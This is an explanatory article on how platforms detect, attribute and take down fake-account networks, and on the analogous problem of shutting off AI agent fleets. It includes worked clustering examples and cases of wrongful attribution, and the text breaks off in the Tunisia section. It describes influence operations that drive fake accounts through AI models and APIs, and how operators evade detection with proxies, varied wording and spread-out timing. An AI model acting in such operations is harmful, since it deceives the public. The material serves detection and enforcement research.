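# Taking down fake account networks and shutting off AI agent fleets: what platform enforcement shows about attribution errors

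## What is a network takedown, and what is its counterpart for AI agents?

A network takedown is the removal, all at once, of an account network, which is a group of social media accounts that a platform believes one operator secretly runs. The operator is the person or organization that runs the accounts from day to day, while a sponsor pays for the work and may never log in. Social media companies have carried out such takedowns since 2017. Companies that sell access to AI models now face a similar job when many automated agents misbehave. They have to work out which agents belong together, who is responsible for them and what to shut off.

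Meta (called Facebook until 2021) coined the usual name for the offence, coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. The *Inauthentic Behavior* chapter of Meta's rules first defines a broader offence, deception by "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals", where assets are accounts, Pages (the public profiles of organizations and causes) and groups. The deception counts as CIB when false identities are central to it and the operators actively work to evade detection or to pass as authentic. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) used a narrower definition that also required an effort to manipulate public debate, a condition Meta has since dropped.

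In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that the offence is concealing who is behind a campaign or how little support it has. The content does not decide the matter. Most of it, he wrote, is not provably false and would be acceptable political talk if real supporters shared it. Lesser deception, often spam for profit, can bring a milder response. Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* lists warnings and reduced distribution alongside removal.

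### One takedown from start to finish

On 31 July 2018, Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. Meta's *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018) describes the sequence of events in unusual detail.

The lead came from an earlier case. In 2017 the company had disabled accounts of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russia-based organization that had posed as American activists online, and company staff were still following up thousands of leads from that case. Many turned up nothing because the IRA had also interacted with many genuine Pages, but one led to a Page called "Resisters". A disabled IRA account had shared an event hosted by that Page, and an IRA account had been one of the Page's administrators for seven minutes. Investigators then traced the other accounts from there.

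The investigation took about two weeks from the first identification. Chad Greene, the company's director of security, explained in Facebook (2018), a set of posts on its methods, that investigators prefer to keep watching while they are still learning, because a removal tips off the operator. They act sooner when someone is in danger or an event is close. In this case, "Resisters" was promoting a protest in Washington on 10 to 12 August, so the company brought the removal forward.

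Facebook took down the whole network in one morning. More than 290,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Pages. Facebook cancelled the event listing, contacted the administrators of five legitimate Pages that had unwittingly co-hosted the event, and began telling about 2,600 interested users what had happened. It shared its findings with law enforcement, Congress, other technology companies and an outside research group. It also published details the same day, including that the network had spent roughly $11,000 on advertising. Facebook did not say who was responsible, because it had found real but limited evidence of a link to the IRA and thought that another group might have copied the IRA's methods.

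After the report, Meta searches, both automatically and manually, for accounts connected to networks it has already removed, in case the operator returns, and takes those down too. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), for example, Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, went inactive on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and reappeared in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to vote.

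### From single announcements to half-yearly reports

The practice grew out of the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. In September 2017, Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos, disclosed about 470 inauthentic accounts and Pages that had bought roughly $100,000 of advertising over two years (Stamos, 2017). He claimed that they were affiliated with one another and, separately, that they were "likely" operated from Russia. The term CIB came into use the following summer. The earliest announcement listed as an example in an explainer published that December (Gleicher, 2018) was the July takedown described above.

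By October 2019 the company had announced more than 50 takedowns in a year, and Gleicher promised regular reports instead of a post for every case. According to Meta's list of its disclosures, it published monthly CIB reports from March 2020 to February 2022, then quarterly "adversarial threat reports" that also covered spying and other abuse, and since late 2025 it has published reports roughly every six months.

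By the August 2026 edition, Meta had counted networks from 81 countries that targeted at least 135. Russia accounted for 53 networks, Iran for 41 and China for 14. In earlier testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Meta had counted 68 countries of origin and more than 200 operations. These totals cover only the networks that Meta found and chose to publish, and Meta states in its rules that the reports leave out other enforcement. The totals reflect Meta's conclusions and don't include a count of those that turned out to be mistaken.

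Individual networks are often small. One of the Russian networks in the August report consisted of seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts, which promoted a fabricated think tank called the International Burke Institute. The lead came from OpenAI. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users were generating the institute's social media posts. The operation therefore had accounts at two companies, and each company could close only the accounts on its own services.

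### Agents, fleets and the chain of control

The people behind the Burke posts typed requests into a chatbot and copied the results elsewhere. An AI agent does much of that work itself. It is a program in which an AI model acts over many steps, such as posting, browsing or running code, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. An agent fleet is many agents run by one operator, often using the same model. The provider is the company that serves the model.

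Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agentic systems extensively at scale, but one network in the same report comes fairly close. A commercial operation based in Israel, probably working for several clients, had connected clusters of fake accounts to an AI company's API, which lets software send requests to a model. The accounts wrote comments that fitted the conversation, which increased engagement with the operation's main brands. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It could not cut off the API connection, which ran between the operator and another company.

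There are usually several links between a provider and an agent's actions in the world, and someone can cut any of them. A suspension is reversible and keeps the records of the account or agent, while a revocation permanently withdraws the credentials or permission it uses to act.

| Link | What it is | Suspension | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | The customer's account with the provider, with its contract and its bill | The provider refuses all the customer's requests for a time and keeps settings and logs | The provider ends the customer's access for good |
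| Workspace | A compartment of that account, for one team or project | One project stops while the others run on | The provider or the customer permanently withdraws the project's access |
| Access key | A secret string that a program sends with each request to show which customer is asking | The key stops working until someone switches it back on | The key is dead, and every program that relied on it needs a new one |
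| Agent | The running program | The operator pauses it with its memory and task record intact | The operator permanently withdraws the agent's own credentials and permissions |
| End user | The person or business the agent works for, often the customer's own client | The customer stops serving that one user for a time | The customer bars that user permanently |
| Accounts on other sites | The email, social media or code-hosting accounts through which the agent acts | The other site locks the account | The other site closes it, or withdraws the agent's permission to use it |

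Different companies can shut off different parts of an AI agent fleet. The model provider can revoke a customer's key, but it may be unable to tell agents or end users apart if the customer sends all their requests through that key. Other companies control the accounts the agents use, so an operator who loses a key may still have a working social media account and can connect it to a rival's model.

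A cut-off higher in the chain also has a wider scope. Blocking an organization stops every workspace, key and agent beneath it, including those unrelated to the complaint. Even when a provider permanently revokes a key, the person who used it may return the same afternoon with another, unless the provider also bars the organization and recognizes it when it returns. If a suspension was a mistake, the provider can reverse it, because whatever was suspended still exists.

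### Three judgments

Attribution here covers three separate judgments: which accounts or agents belong together, what they did wrong, and who is responsible. In ordinary speech, attributing an attack means naming the attacker, but deciding what to cut off requires more than a name.

Suppose a provider shuts off forty agents that post hotel reviews. It has concluded that they form one fleet, that the reviews are fake, and that a booking company called Larkspur is behind them. Any one of these conclusions could be wrong while the other two are right. The grouping is wrong if Larkspur ordered the fake reviews but used only thirty-nine of the agents, and the fortieth belongs to an unrelated firm that rents servers from the same host. That firm has lost its agent because of someone else's fraud, and the provider should restore it. The judgment about conduct is wrong if real guests dictated the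 reviews and the agents only typed them up, in which case the provider should restore all forty. The attribution to Larkspur is wrong if a thief is running the agents with Larkspur's stolen access key. In that case the agents should stay off, and Larkspur needs a new key.

A similar real case occurred in November 2026. Before local elections on the 28th, Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report. Meta agreed that the accounts were fake and removed those its systems had not already disabled. In one report, the Taiwanese government sorted 2,400 of the accounts into 27 clusters with similar names and judged that operators in China or Russia had created them in bulk, probably to influence the vote. In another, it tied some 260 accounts to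 more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most of them aimed at the ruling party's politicians and policies. Meta's spokesperson replied that none of the accounts had posted about election topics and that most had no followers. Meta and Taiwan therefore agreed that the accounts were fake but disagreed about what they had done, and Taiwan's own report left open which of the two countries was responsible.

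Platforms often deliberately leave the third judgment incomplete. Explaining the July 2018 takedown, Stamos split that judgment into two steps, identifying the group with operational responsibility and then tying that group to a sponsor. He added that Facebook could enforce its rules without confidently doing either. In the Burke case, OpenAI placed the ChatGPT users in Russia and found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but said it could not determine how the two groups were connected.

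How much a platform removes still depends on who is responsible. Under Gleicher's 2019 policy, the company would remove the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved in a domestic campaign. If a foreign actor or a government was behind the campaign, it would also remove everything on the platform connected to the people and organizations responsible. This is in tension with Gleicher's statement, in the same post, that the company acts on behavior and not on who the actors are. A platform can establish that a network is deceptive without knowing who runs it, but it can hardly apply the wider penalty fairly without that knowledge.

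The first two judgments are related differently for AI agents. On social media, hidden common control is itself the offence. An agency that openly manages forty clients' Pages breaks no rule, but once Meta has shown that one operator runs forty accounts under forty false names in order to deceive, it has shown most of the wrongdoing. By contrast, a customer who runs a thousand agents on one AI provider's model may be doing nothing wrong, and the common control is usually not hidden, because the provider bills that customer for all of them. Some fleets do commit the social media offence, when their agents pose as a thousand separate people on somebody else's site. The provider then has to show that the agents posed as separate people, because proving that they share an operator doesn't establish wrongdoing.

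Meta takes down hostile networks "as a whole, rather than removing them piecemeal", so that the operator has less to rebuild from. That is reasonable when every account in the network was part of the deception, but shutting off a whole fleet of AI agents can also stop legitimate work. In a fleet of a thousand agents, ten may be posting fake reviews while the other 990 answer customers' emails.

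## How do platforms decide that many accounts have one operator?

To remove a whole network, a platform has to work out which accounts are in it. Operators hide this, so investigators infer it from shared devices and funding, and from similarities in when the accounts act and what they post. Sometimes another company or the police supply a link that the platform could not have found itself. Nearly all of these similarities can also occur between accounts run by strangers, so investigators have to judge how likely a coincidence is.

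### Traces of a shared operator

At each login, a platform can record the device, the browser and the IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection. Someone who runs a thousand accounts seldom has a separate device for each one, so many of the accounts log in from the same devices. In its August 2026 report, Meta described a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used fake giveaways to draw people, mostly in the United States, into gift-card fraud. The operators presented the accounts as being in many countries, but a small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large number of the accounts, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

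When a network buys advertisements, the platform also has payment records to examine. The operators of the fabricated Burke institute, which claimed to be in Israel, spent about $6,400 on advertisements and paid mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Only the platform has its login, device and payment records, so its investigators have a large advantage over outside researchers, who can rarely check the result.

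Careful operators avoid such overlaps. One Iranian network in Meta's report used clean devices and proxy servers, which relay a connection so it appears to come from somewhere else. Another kept separate staff and devices for each of its fake news brands. Innocent people often overlap, because a household, a university or a mobile network can put many users behind one IP address. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that a few addresses had more than 100,000 active users each in a single day of Facebook logins.

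Timing is only partly public, since anyone can see when an account posts but only the platform sees when it logs in or what it reads. According to Meta, a Russian network aimed at the 2026 Hungarian election kept dormant Pages in reserve and renamed them simultaneously just before its campaigns began. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria posted identical messages from different accounts in very quick succession. People acting independently also post in bursts, such as after a goal or an earthquake, so one burst is weak evidence of a single operator. The evidence is much stronger when the same accounts repeat a pattern for weeks.

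Reused material, such as images, links, phrases and names, is the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect. The giveaway network's posts contained coded strings that Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had shared handles, the changeable names that begin with an @ sign, by using them at different times. Six of these accounts had passed around seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect political donations from both sides.

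Accounts that share handles aren't always working together. In some of the handle-sharing groups, one central account took handles from many others and later gave them back. Pacheco and colleagues presume that the central account was extorting a ransom. If so, a platform that removed the whole cluster would punish the victims along with the extortionist.

Other evidence that links accounts comes from outside the platform. The National Elder Fraud Coordination Center gave Meta email addresses connected with fraud, which led to more than 2,000 accounts, run mainly from Ghana and Nigeria. The accounts used Facebook and Instagram mostly to prepare the fraud, which took place on sites that Meta could not see. Companies sometimes pool such evidence on a large scale. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an operation in which Meta, 14 other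 technology companies and police from ten countries acted against scam networks in West Africa.

Outside evidence can also be ambiguous. Meta found that the long-running Russian campaign Doppelganger and a newer Russian network had outsourced work to the same contractor. One operator might have been behind both, or two separate operators might have used the same contractor. Meta had other reasons to connect them, including similar technical methods and an earlier finding by the US Department of Justice.

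### From similar behavior to a cluster

Investigators need a program to compare millions of accounts. Pacheco and colleagues set out a general procedure that works on public data. Investigators first guess what unrelated people would be unlikely to do, such as repost the same obscure posts. The program then records which accounts did it, scores how similar each pair of accounts is, and searches for groups among the most similar pairs.

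An invented example with five accounts shows the arithmetic. A city plans a new tram line, and a taxi company has hired a public relations firm to stir up opposition. The firm secretly runs three accounts, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Dora is a real shopkeeper on the route who opposes the tram for her own reasons. Eli lives nearby and mostly posts about cooking. A researcher has collected a month of reposts by 10,000 accounts, including these five.

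The first step is to record what each account reposted. The second is to give common posts less weight, because unrelated people often share the same popular post, such as one about a famous goal. In a set of 10,000 accounts, a post's weight is the base-10 logarithm of 10,000 divided by the number of accounts that reposted it. A post that every account shared gets a weight of zero, and one that only ten shared gets a weight of three. Researchers call this scheme TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) and borrowed it from text analysis.

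| Post | Accounts that reposted it | Weight | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dora | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup-final goal | 10,000 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| News report on the tram | 1,000 | 1 | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| Recipe video | 100 | 2 | | | | | yes |
| Map of street closures | 10 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Letter from a florist | 10 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
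| Leaked cost estimate | 10 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Cartoon of the mayor | 10 | 3 | yes | yes | | | |
| Notice of a traders' meeting | 10 | 3 | | | | yes | |

The third step is to compute a similarity for every pair. A usual choice is the cosine, which runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical behavior. When each account has reposted an item at most once, the formula is:

similarity = (sum of squared weights of the posts both accounts shared) ÷ √(sum for the first account × sum for the second account)

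Ana and Cleo have the news report and three obscure posts in common, so the top line is 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28. Ana's own total is 37 and Cleo's is 28, so their similarity is 28 ÷ √(37 × 28), or 0.87. The results for the other pairs are as follows.

| | Ben | Cleo | Dora | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Ben | | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Cleo | | | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Dora | | | | 0.08 |

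Without the weighting, every post would count equally, and Ana and Eli would score 0.47 merely because both shared the goal and the news report.

The fourth step is to keep only the links above a threshold, and the fifth is to extract the clusters, meaning every set of accounts connected by a chain of links. With a threshold of 0.8, the three links among Ana, Ben and Cleo remain, and the program returns exactly the firm's accounts. With a threshold of 0.6, the link between Cleo and Dora also remains, and that one link is enough to add Dora to the cluster, even though her similarity to Ana and to Ben is still below the threshold. In a large network, a cluster can grow this way to include accounts many links away from those that first aroused suspicion.

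Researchers often keep a fixed share of the links between accounts instead of setting a minimum similarity score. For a study of posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organization in the Syrian civil war, Pacheco and colleagues dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept the strongest 0.5 percent of links among the rest. Two of the resulting groups stood out, one spreading messages in favor of the White Helmets and the other against them. However, a fixed share always links some accounts, because even among 10,000 strangers some pairs will be the most alike. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that people inspect the clusters. They also propose shuffling the data at random to measure how often a given similarity would arise by chance.

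The choice of behavior matters as much as the threshold. In another case study, the researchers linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections. Strangers would hardly ever do that by accident, but the largest cluster on the day they examined consisted of 404 accounts that had posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. One program wrote the posts, but that did not mean one person ran the accounts. Share buttons on news sites can also make unrelated accounts look linked, because they fill in identical text for everyone who presses them.

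### SynchroTrap and the data only Facebook had

Facebook was already running a system of this type in 2013, using records that no outsider could have obtained. Cao and colleagues at Duke University and Facebook called it SynchroTrap. It stored each action as a user, a time and a constraint, something the operator can't easily vary. The constraint was the IP address for logins and photo uploads, and the target Page, account or app for likes, follows and app installations.

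Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set period of each other, such as an hour. To score a pair of accounts over a week, SynchroTrap divided the number of matched actions by the number of distinct actions the two had taken, a measure called the Jaccard similarity. If two accounts took 20 actions each and had 15 matches, they took 25 distinct actions in total and their score is 0.6. The system dropped pairs with low scores, grouped the accounts that were still connected, and treated any group above a certain size as malicious.

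Accounts run by one operator tend to act at similar times because the operator has a limited number of machines and customers who pay for followers want a certain number by a certain date. In one case, 450 accounts that advertised diet pills uploaded their photos from a handful of IP addresses over a week, while the uploads of 450 ordinary users were spread throughout the day and came from far more addresses.

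In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff examined random samples and confirmed between 99 and 100 percent of them as malicious, depending on the type of action. That is a very good result, although the reviewers worked for Facebook, and at 99 percent about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts caught for liking Pages would have been mistakes. Facebook's response did less harm to wrongly flagged users than a ban would have. It gave large groups CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles used to check that a user is human, and cancelled the campaign's actions.

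An operator can try to evade the system by spreading actions over more hours, addresses or targets. Cao and colleagues derived an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target undetected, but for a week of one-hour periods their formula gives about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to constrain any operator. In practice, evasion is harder because more addresses cost money and a slower campaign may miss the customer's deadline.

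### Genuine campaigners look coordinated too

SynchroTrap dealt mainly with spam and purchased popularity, which are easier to identify because few honest users upload the same diet advertisement every hour for a week. Political campaigns are harder to judge because real supporters also repeat each other's messages, often on request. A strict threshold protected Dora in the tram example, but it may do the opposite in real data.

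Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, studied the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most during the campaign. They objected to fixed thresholds, which divide accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated at an arbitrary point, so they raised the threshold in small steps and observed which communities held together. One of the tightest was a small group protesting against the loan charge, a tax on income that employers had disguised as loans. Most of its members remained when only the strongest tenth of links were left. The much larger community of Labour supporters thinned out steadily as the threshold rose.

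Another small group campaigned for women born in the 1950s who lost out when the state pension age rose. Its most similar members were densely connected to one another, as you would expect of people who had organized themselves. A platform that removed only the most tightly coordinated accounts in this data would have removed some of these activists first.

The usual remedy, checking whether the accounts are bots, doesn't establish whether they have one operator. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relation between how coordinated an account was and how automated it appeared to be. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could make the comparison, most of the coordinated accounts behaved like humans. Those accounts could have been run by sincere campaigners, paid staff, or a mixture of the two.

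*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. Fans of a singer may coordinate honestly and harmlessly, and one person with a single fake account can deceive people without coordinating with anyone. Similarity scores measure only coordination. Nizzoli and colleagues cite a 2020 test by Vargas, Emami and Traynor in which, under realistic conditions, measures of coordination failed to distinguish activists and fans from deceptive networks.

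Researchers have not settled on a common standard since then. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers and found little agreement on what coordination is, and methods so varied that results are hard to compare. They also point out that the result depends on which activity the analyst examines. For example, the same accounts can look closely coordinated by their retweets but unrelated by their images.

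After grouping accounts, platforms therefore need to judge whether each group is malicious. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), the summary of a conference talk, describes how LinkedIn first grouped accounts that shared one or more characteristics and then scored each cluster as benign or malicious. Separating these steps makes sense because a cluster of new accounts from one address might come from a fraud or a training course. However, the scoring needs new evidence, because it adds little if it uses only the similarities that produced the cluster.

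### From the core of a network to its associates

Once investigators are confident about a core set of accounts, they look for others connected to it. In May 2020 Facebook started from Pages it had already removed for impersonation and found fake accounts posing as politicians and news outlets in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. It linked these to people associated with the Zanyari Agency, part of the regional government's intelligence services, and removed 324 Pages, 72 Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts and five groups.

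Facebook's *May 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) kept Gleicher's two-level rule on how much such a removal could cover. It made clear that the narrower level, for domestic, non-government campaigns, covered both fake and authentic accounts "directly involved in this activity", so using a real name did not protect an account. The wider level, for foreign and government campaigns, covered everything connected to the operation or the people behind it.

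The difference between "directly involved" and "connected" would matter to Dora. Under the domestic rule, she keeps her account unless investigators decide that she took part in the deception. Suppose instead that the taxi company is foreign and the Cleo account helps run the Page of the local traders' association. The wider rule covers that Page because it is connected to the operation, even if every trader in the association is real. Facebook did not specify how distant a connection could be and still count. It removed 1,365 accounts, Pages and groups across its two takedowns that month, and did not separate the fake ones from the authentic ones in its announcement.

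It is sensible for platforms to extend a takedown beyond the fake accounts to leave the operator less to rebuild from, but this reason is weaker for accounts further from the core of the network. A Page administrator has some control over what the Page does, while a follower or an occasional contact has none.

Meta has sometimes used a milder response for people loosely connected to accounts it disables. After it disabled accounts belonging to two militant groups in Pakistan, it messaged about 130,000 younger users who had connections to them, explaining the connection, warning of possible further enforcement and linking to educational material. Meta deliberately set the criteria wide enough to include even the most tenuous contacts, which does less harm when people receive a warning and keep their accounts.

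Investigators also have to decide what they mean by one network. According to The News International's *X finds 200 bots pushing anti-data center propaganda* (2026), in August 2026 X identified 200 accounts trying to turn Americans against AI data centers and said they were part of a bot farm of roughly 200,000. The 200 shared a subject, while the larger group consisted of accounts tied to the farm. If such a farm works for many clients, all its accounts may have one operator but serve unconnected sponsors. The operator's conduct would then justify closing the farm, but attributing the data center campaign to every client would be wrong.

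### When AI runs the accounts

Every coordinated inauthentic network that Meta described in August 2026 had used generative AI in a way Meta could identify, ranging from a profile photo to automated production of text, images and video. About a year earlier, only the best-equipped operators had used AI to produce content, and only occasionally.

AI weakens evidence from wording most, because a model can phrase one message in many ways. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, when the best-known text generator was OpenAI's GPT-2. They compared hashtags partly because a campaign that varies its language still has to reach the same audience. The Israeli network that automated its comments through an AI company's API had a similar weakness. Its comments had to promote its main accounts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child", so many had to appear under the same few accounts,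 however much the wording varied. A system that compares targets, as SynchroTrap did, could still detect that pattern.

Signs of automation are becoming less useful because honest users have AI tools too. In October 2026, Meta's automated systems suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition during its protests against President Trump, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026). The article's headline has Meta denying the suspension, but in the text Meta apologizes and explains that a tool linked to Anthropic's Claude had read posts and hashtags at about four times normal human speed. If that explanation is right, software behavior that once pointed to a bot came from a real organization's account. Similar prose is also poor evidence of a common operator when unrelated people use the same model.

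Dormant accounts are hard to link because they leave little behavior to analyze. Meta disabled more than 575,000 mass-produced Facebook accounts, made mostly in Pakistan, under its fraud rules, and did not classify them as coordinated inauthentic behavior. Most were dormant, with so few posts and friends that the usual detection systems had nothing to work with. Their names helped expose them. A program had apparently assembled the names from Hindi characters without regard for the language, and some were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants, similar to "Sssss Kkkkk" in English. Patterns in how the accounts had registered were further evidence.

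Meta was lucky that the operator made a mistake with the names. Anyone with a list of real Hindi names or a language model could avoid it, and Meta would then have to rely on the registration data. Those data can show that one party made the accounts, but not who will use them. Meta thinks the accounts were probably stock, left to age so that they would look more trustworthy, and that their makers may have intended them for other operators, though it could not rule out that the makers planned to use them themselves. Another network in the report, which worked from France and Spain and probably served Russian clients, had apparently obtained some of its fake profiles from account farms. Two otherwise unrelated buyers from the same farm would own accounts with a common origin.

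Meta nevertheless thinks behavioral detection still works against influence operations that use AI, because it identified the networks in the report through their behavior, technical indicators and connections, which are difficult to disguise completely. This is plausible for now, since an operator who can use AI to write a biography in seconds still needs devices, internet connections and a way to pay for advertising. Meta expects the advantage to shrink as AI agents improve.

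The evidence for the claim is weaker than it looks, though, because Meta is assessing its own work and can count only the networks it found. Any network that used AI well enough to escape detection would be missing from the report, so the published cases would look much the same whether such networks were rare or common. Meta also found one of the published networks, the Burke network, because of a tip from OpenAI.

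## When have platforms attributed accounts to the wrong people?

A platform can wrongly suspend an innocent person's account, or it can suspend an account that deserves it but blame the wrong operator. Twitter made both errors in its best-known list of Russian accounts.

### The list of Russian trolls

In autumn 2017, Twitter gave Congress a list of roughly 2,750 accounts that it had suspended and linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization. The House intelligence committee published the list and wrote in a memo that the accounts impersonated American news outlets, parties and political groups. But one of the accounts, @RobbyDelaware, belonged to a man from California.

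Motherboard (2017) confirmed Robert Delaware's identity from his Facebook account and his correspondence with Twitter. He had moved in 2010 to Georgia, the country on Russia's southern border, where he taught English and acted in commercials. He tweeted mostly about books, films and television. Twitter had suspended his account on 17 October and had not answered his requests for an explanation.

Delaware suspected that Twitter had linked him to the trolls because he used one of their hashtags. On 11 September 2014, Russian trolls spread a false report of an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana under the hashtag #ColumbianChemicals. Delaware suspected a hoax and used the hashtag the same day to alert the Department of Homeland Security. Global Voices (2018) found that he had also warned Twitter's security team and posted a list of about 100 accounts involved. A search for that hashtag,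 combined with a location near Russia and a few tweets in Russian, would have returned his account along with the trolls'. If Twitter used such a search, it treated his attempt to report the operation as evidence that he belonged to it. Twitter did not confirm his theory.

When Motherboard asked about the case, Twitter replied that it was "confident in the methodology" and suggested that users contact support if they thought someone had taken over their accounts. It restored Delaware's account on 6 November, 20 days after suspending it and within days of the article. Motherboard's follow-up, *Twitter Re-Activated an Account It Told Congress Was Connected to a Russian*, describes emails in which Twitter told Delaware that it had mislabeled his account as spam. That might explain the suspension, but not why the account was on a list of Russian trolls. Twitter would not say whether it would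 correct the list.

Delaware guessed that he was the only real person on the list, but in *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) report that they and a group of journalists identified and spoke to four. By June 2018, about seven months after the list was first published, the House committee had removed those four and some others, though the updated list had grown to 3,841 accounts.

Linvill and Warren, a communication scholar and an economist at Clemson University, then collected what the accounts on the updated list had tweeted from mid-2015 to the end of 2017. They excluded 24 accounts that did not fit the agency's work. Six were commercial accounts promoting things like diets, payday loans and essay writing, and 18 appeared to belong to ordinary people. The 24 made up less than 1 percent of the accounts that had tweeted in that period but produced more than 5 percent of the tweets,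 enough to distort a study that used the list without checking it.

The figure of 18 is based on how the accounts behaved and could be too high or too low. Some of the agency's accounts posted mostly in hashtag word games and made plenty of harmless jokes, so a quiet one might be mistaken for a real person. A real American who posted angrily about politics all day would have looked like a troll and stayed on the list.

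Twitter put Delaware in the wrong network, and because of that mistake it also accused him of deceiving voters and linked him to Russia.

A mistaken grouping can also spread from one company to another. On 10 April 2018, Reddit listed 944 accounts that it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency. A digital artist from Omsk, Siberia, protested that three of the accounts were theirs. Global Voices looked at one and found posts about a video game and growing roses. The artist sometimes used a VPN, which hides a user's location, and had closed one Reddit account and immediately opened another. By 17 April, Reddit had cleared the artist's three accounts and a fourth, which belonged to Robert Delaware.

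By 9 May, Twitter had restricted nearly all of the 106 accounts whose names matched one on Reddit's original list. They included the artist, a marketer in Brazil and, once again, Delaware. Global Voices inferred that Twitter had relied on the first version of Reddit's list with little or no checking. If so, Twitter treated a shared username as proof of a shared owner and missed a correction Reddit had made three weeks earlier.

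### Russian trolls who turned out to be Venezuelan

Linvill and Warren could identify accounts that did not behave like trolls, but not trolls who worked for someone other than the Internet Research Agency. On 8 February 2019, Twitter removed 228 accounts from its public data on the agency because it now believed that a different network, in Venezuela, had run them, according to The Moscow Times' *Twitter Says Troll Accounts Linked to Russia Were Actually Venezuelan, Revises Data* (2019).

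Twitter is reluctant to discuss how it links accounts to networks, but officials described one of the similarities that had misled the company. Whoever created the 228 accounts had used the same relatively obscure internet phone provider as the Russian agency. Sharing an unusual provider is stronger evidence of a link than sharing a popular one. However, a provider that few ordinary people use may be popular among people who create fake accounts, and in that case the coincidence is much less surprising.

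The mistake had already changed the public understanding of Russian interference. Most of the 228 accounts started in mid-2017, and they made the agency look far busier that year than during the 2016 election. In August 2018, the Senate Intelligence Committee showed this apparent surge in a hearing exhibit. Many of the tweets linked to a site called ReportSecret, and the Clemson researchers noticed that most of its articles came from a single partisan website. Bloomberg News then calculated that these copied stories made up as much as 95 percent of the agency's English-language tweets in October 2017. After Twitter's revision, BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that central parts of Bloomberg's analysis were invalid.

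The error had misled Linvill and Warren too. In *Troll Factories*, they described an enormous spike in tweets from right-wing accounts in late July and early August 2017, and took it to mean that the agency was concentrating its resources there. They now concluded that the agency's activity had not surged in mid-2017 and began revising their data.

Outsiders had noticed something odd, but they explained it as a change in Russian tactics. Twitter found the real cause at least six months after others had begun to build on the data. Warren later said that coordinated activity was relatively easy to identify but hard to tie to a particular actor, even with Twitter's internal records.

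Twitter had merged two networks into one and so named the wrong party as responsible for 228 accounts. The error did not entitle anyone to get an account back, because Twitter still regarded them as a trolling network, whoever ran it.

In January 2019, Twitter disclosed 764 accounts in Venezuela that behaved much like suspected Russian ones, but it could not tie them to a foreign government. That June, Twitter disclosed another 33 accounts connected to them and wrote that, despite early signs of a Russian link, further analysis suggested a commercial operator in Venezuela.

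An update to an attribution is a refinement if the earlier published statement is still true, and a correction if it isn't. The June announcement was a refinement because the accounts were still Venezuelan and Twitter now knew more about who ran them. The February announcement was a correction because it withdrew the claim that the Russian agency had run the 228 accounts.

Meta made a refinement of this sort in its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), updating its attribution of a persistent Iranian influence operation to "Endless Mayfly", a specific Iran-linked operation. Meta still considered the activity Iranian, so the update is no evidence that it had removed the wrong accounts. The new name also would not help a user whom Meta had included in the network by mistake. Such updates therefore don't belong in a count of wrongful removals.

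### Tunisia, May 2020

The Tunisian case is harder to interpret because Facebook carried out a deliberate takedown and made an admitted mistake at about the same time. On 29 and 30 May 2020, it disabled the accounts of dozens of people in Tunisia and abroad, telling them that they were not eligible to use Facebook and that the decision was final. Access Now's *Transparency required* (2020) reports that Tunisian organizations compiled a list of more than 60 disabled accounts.

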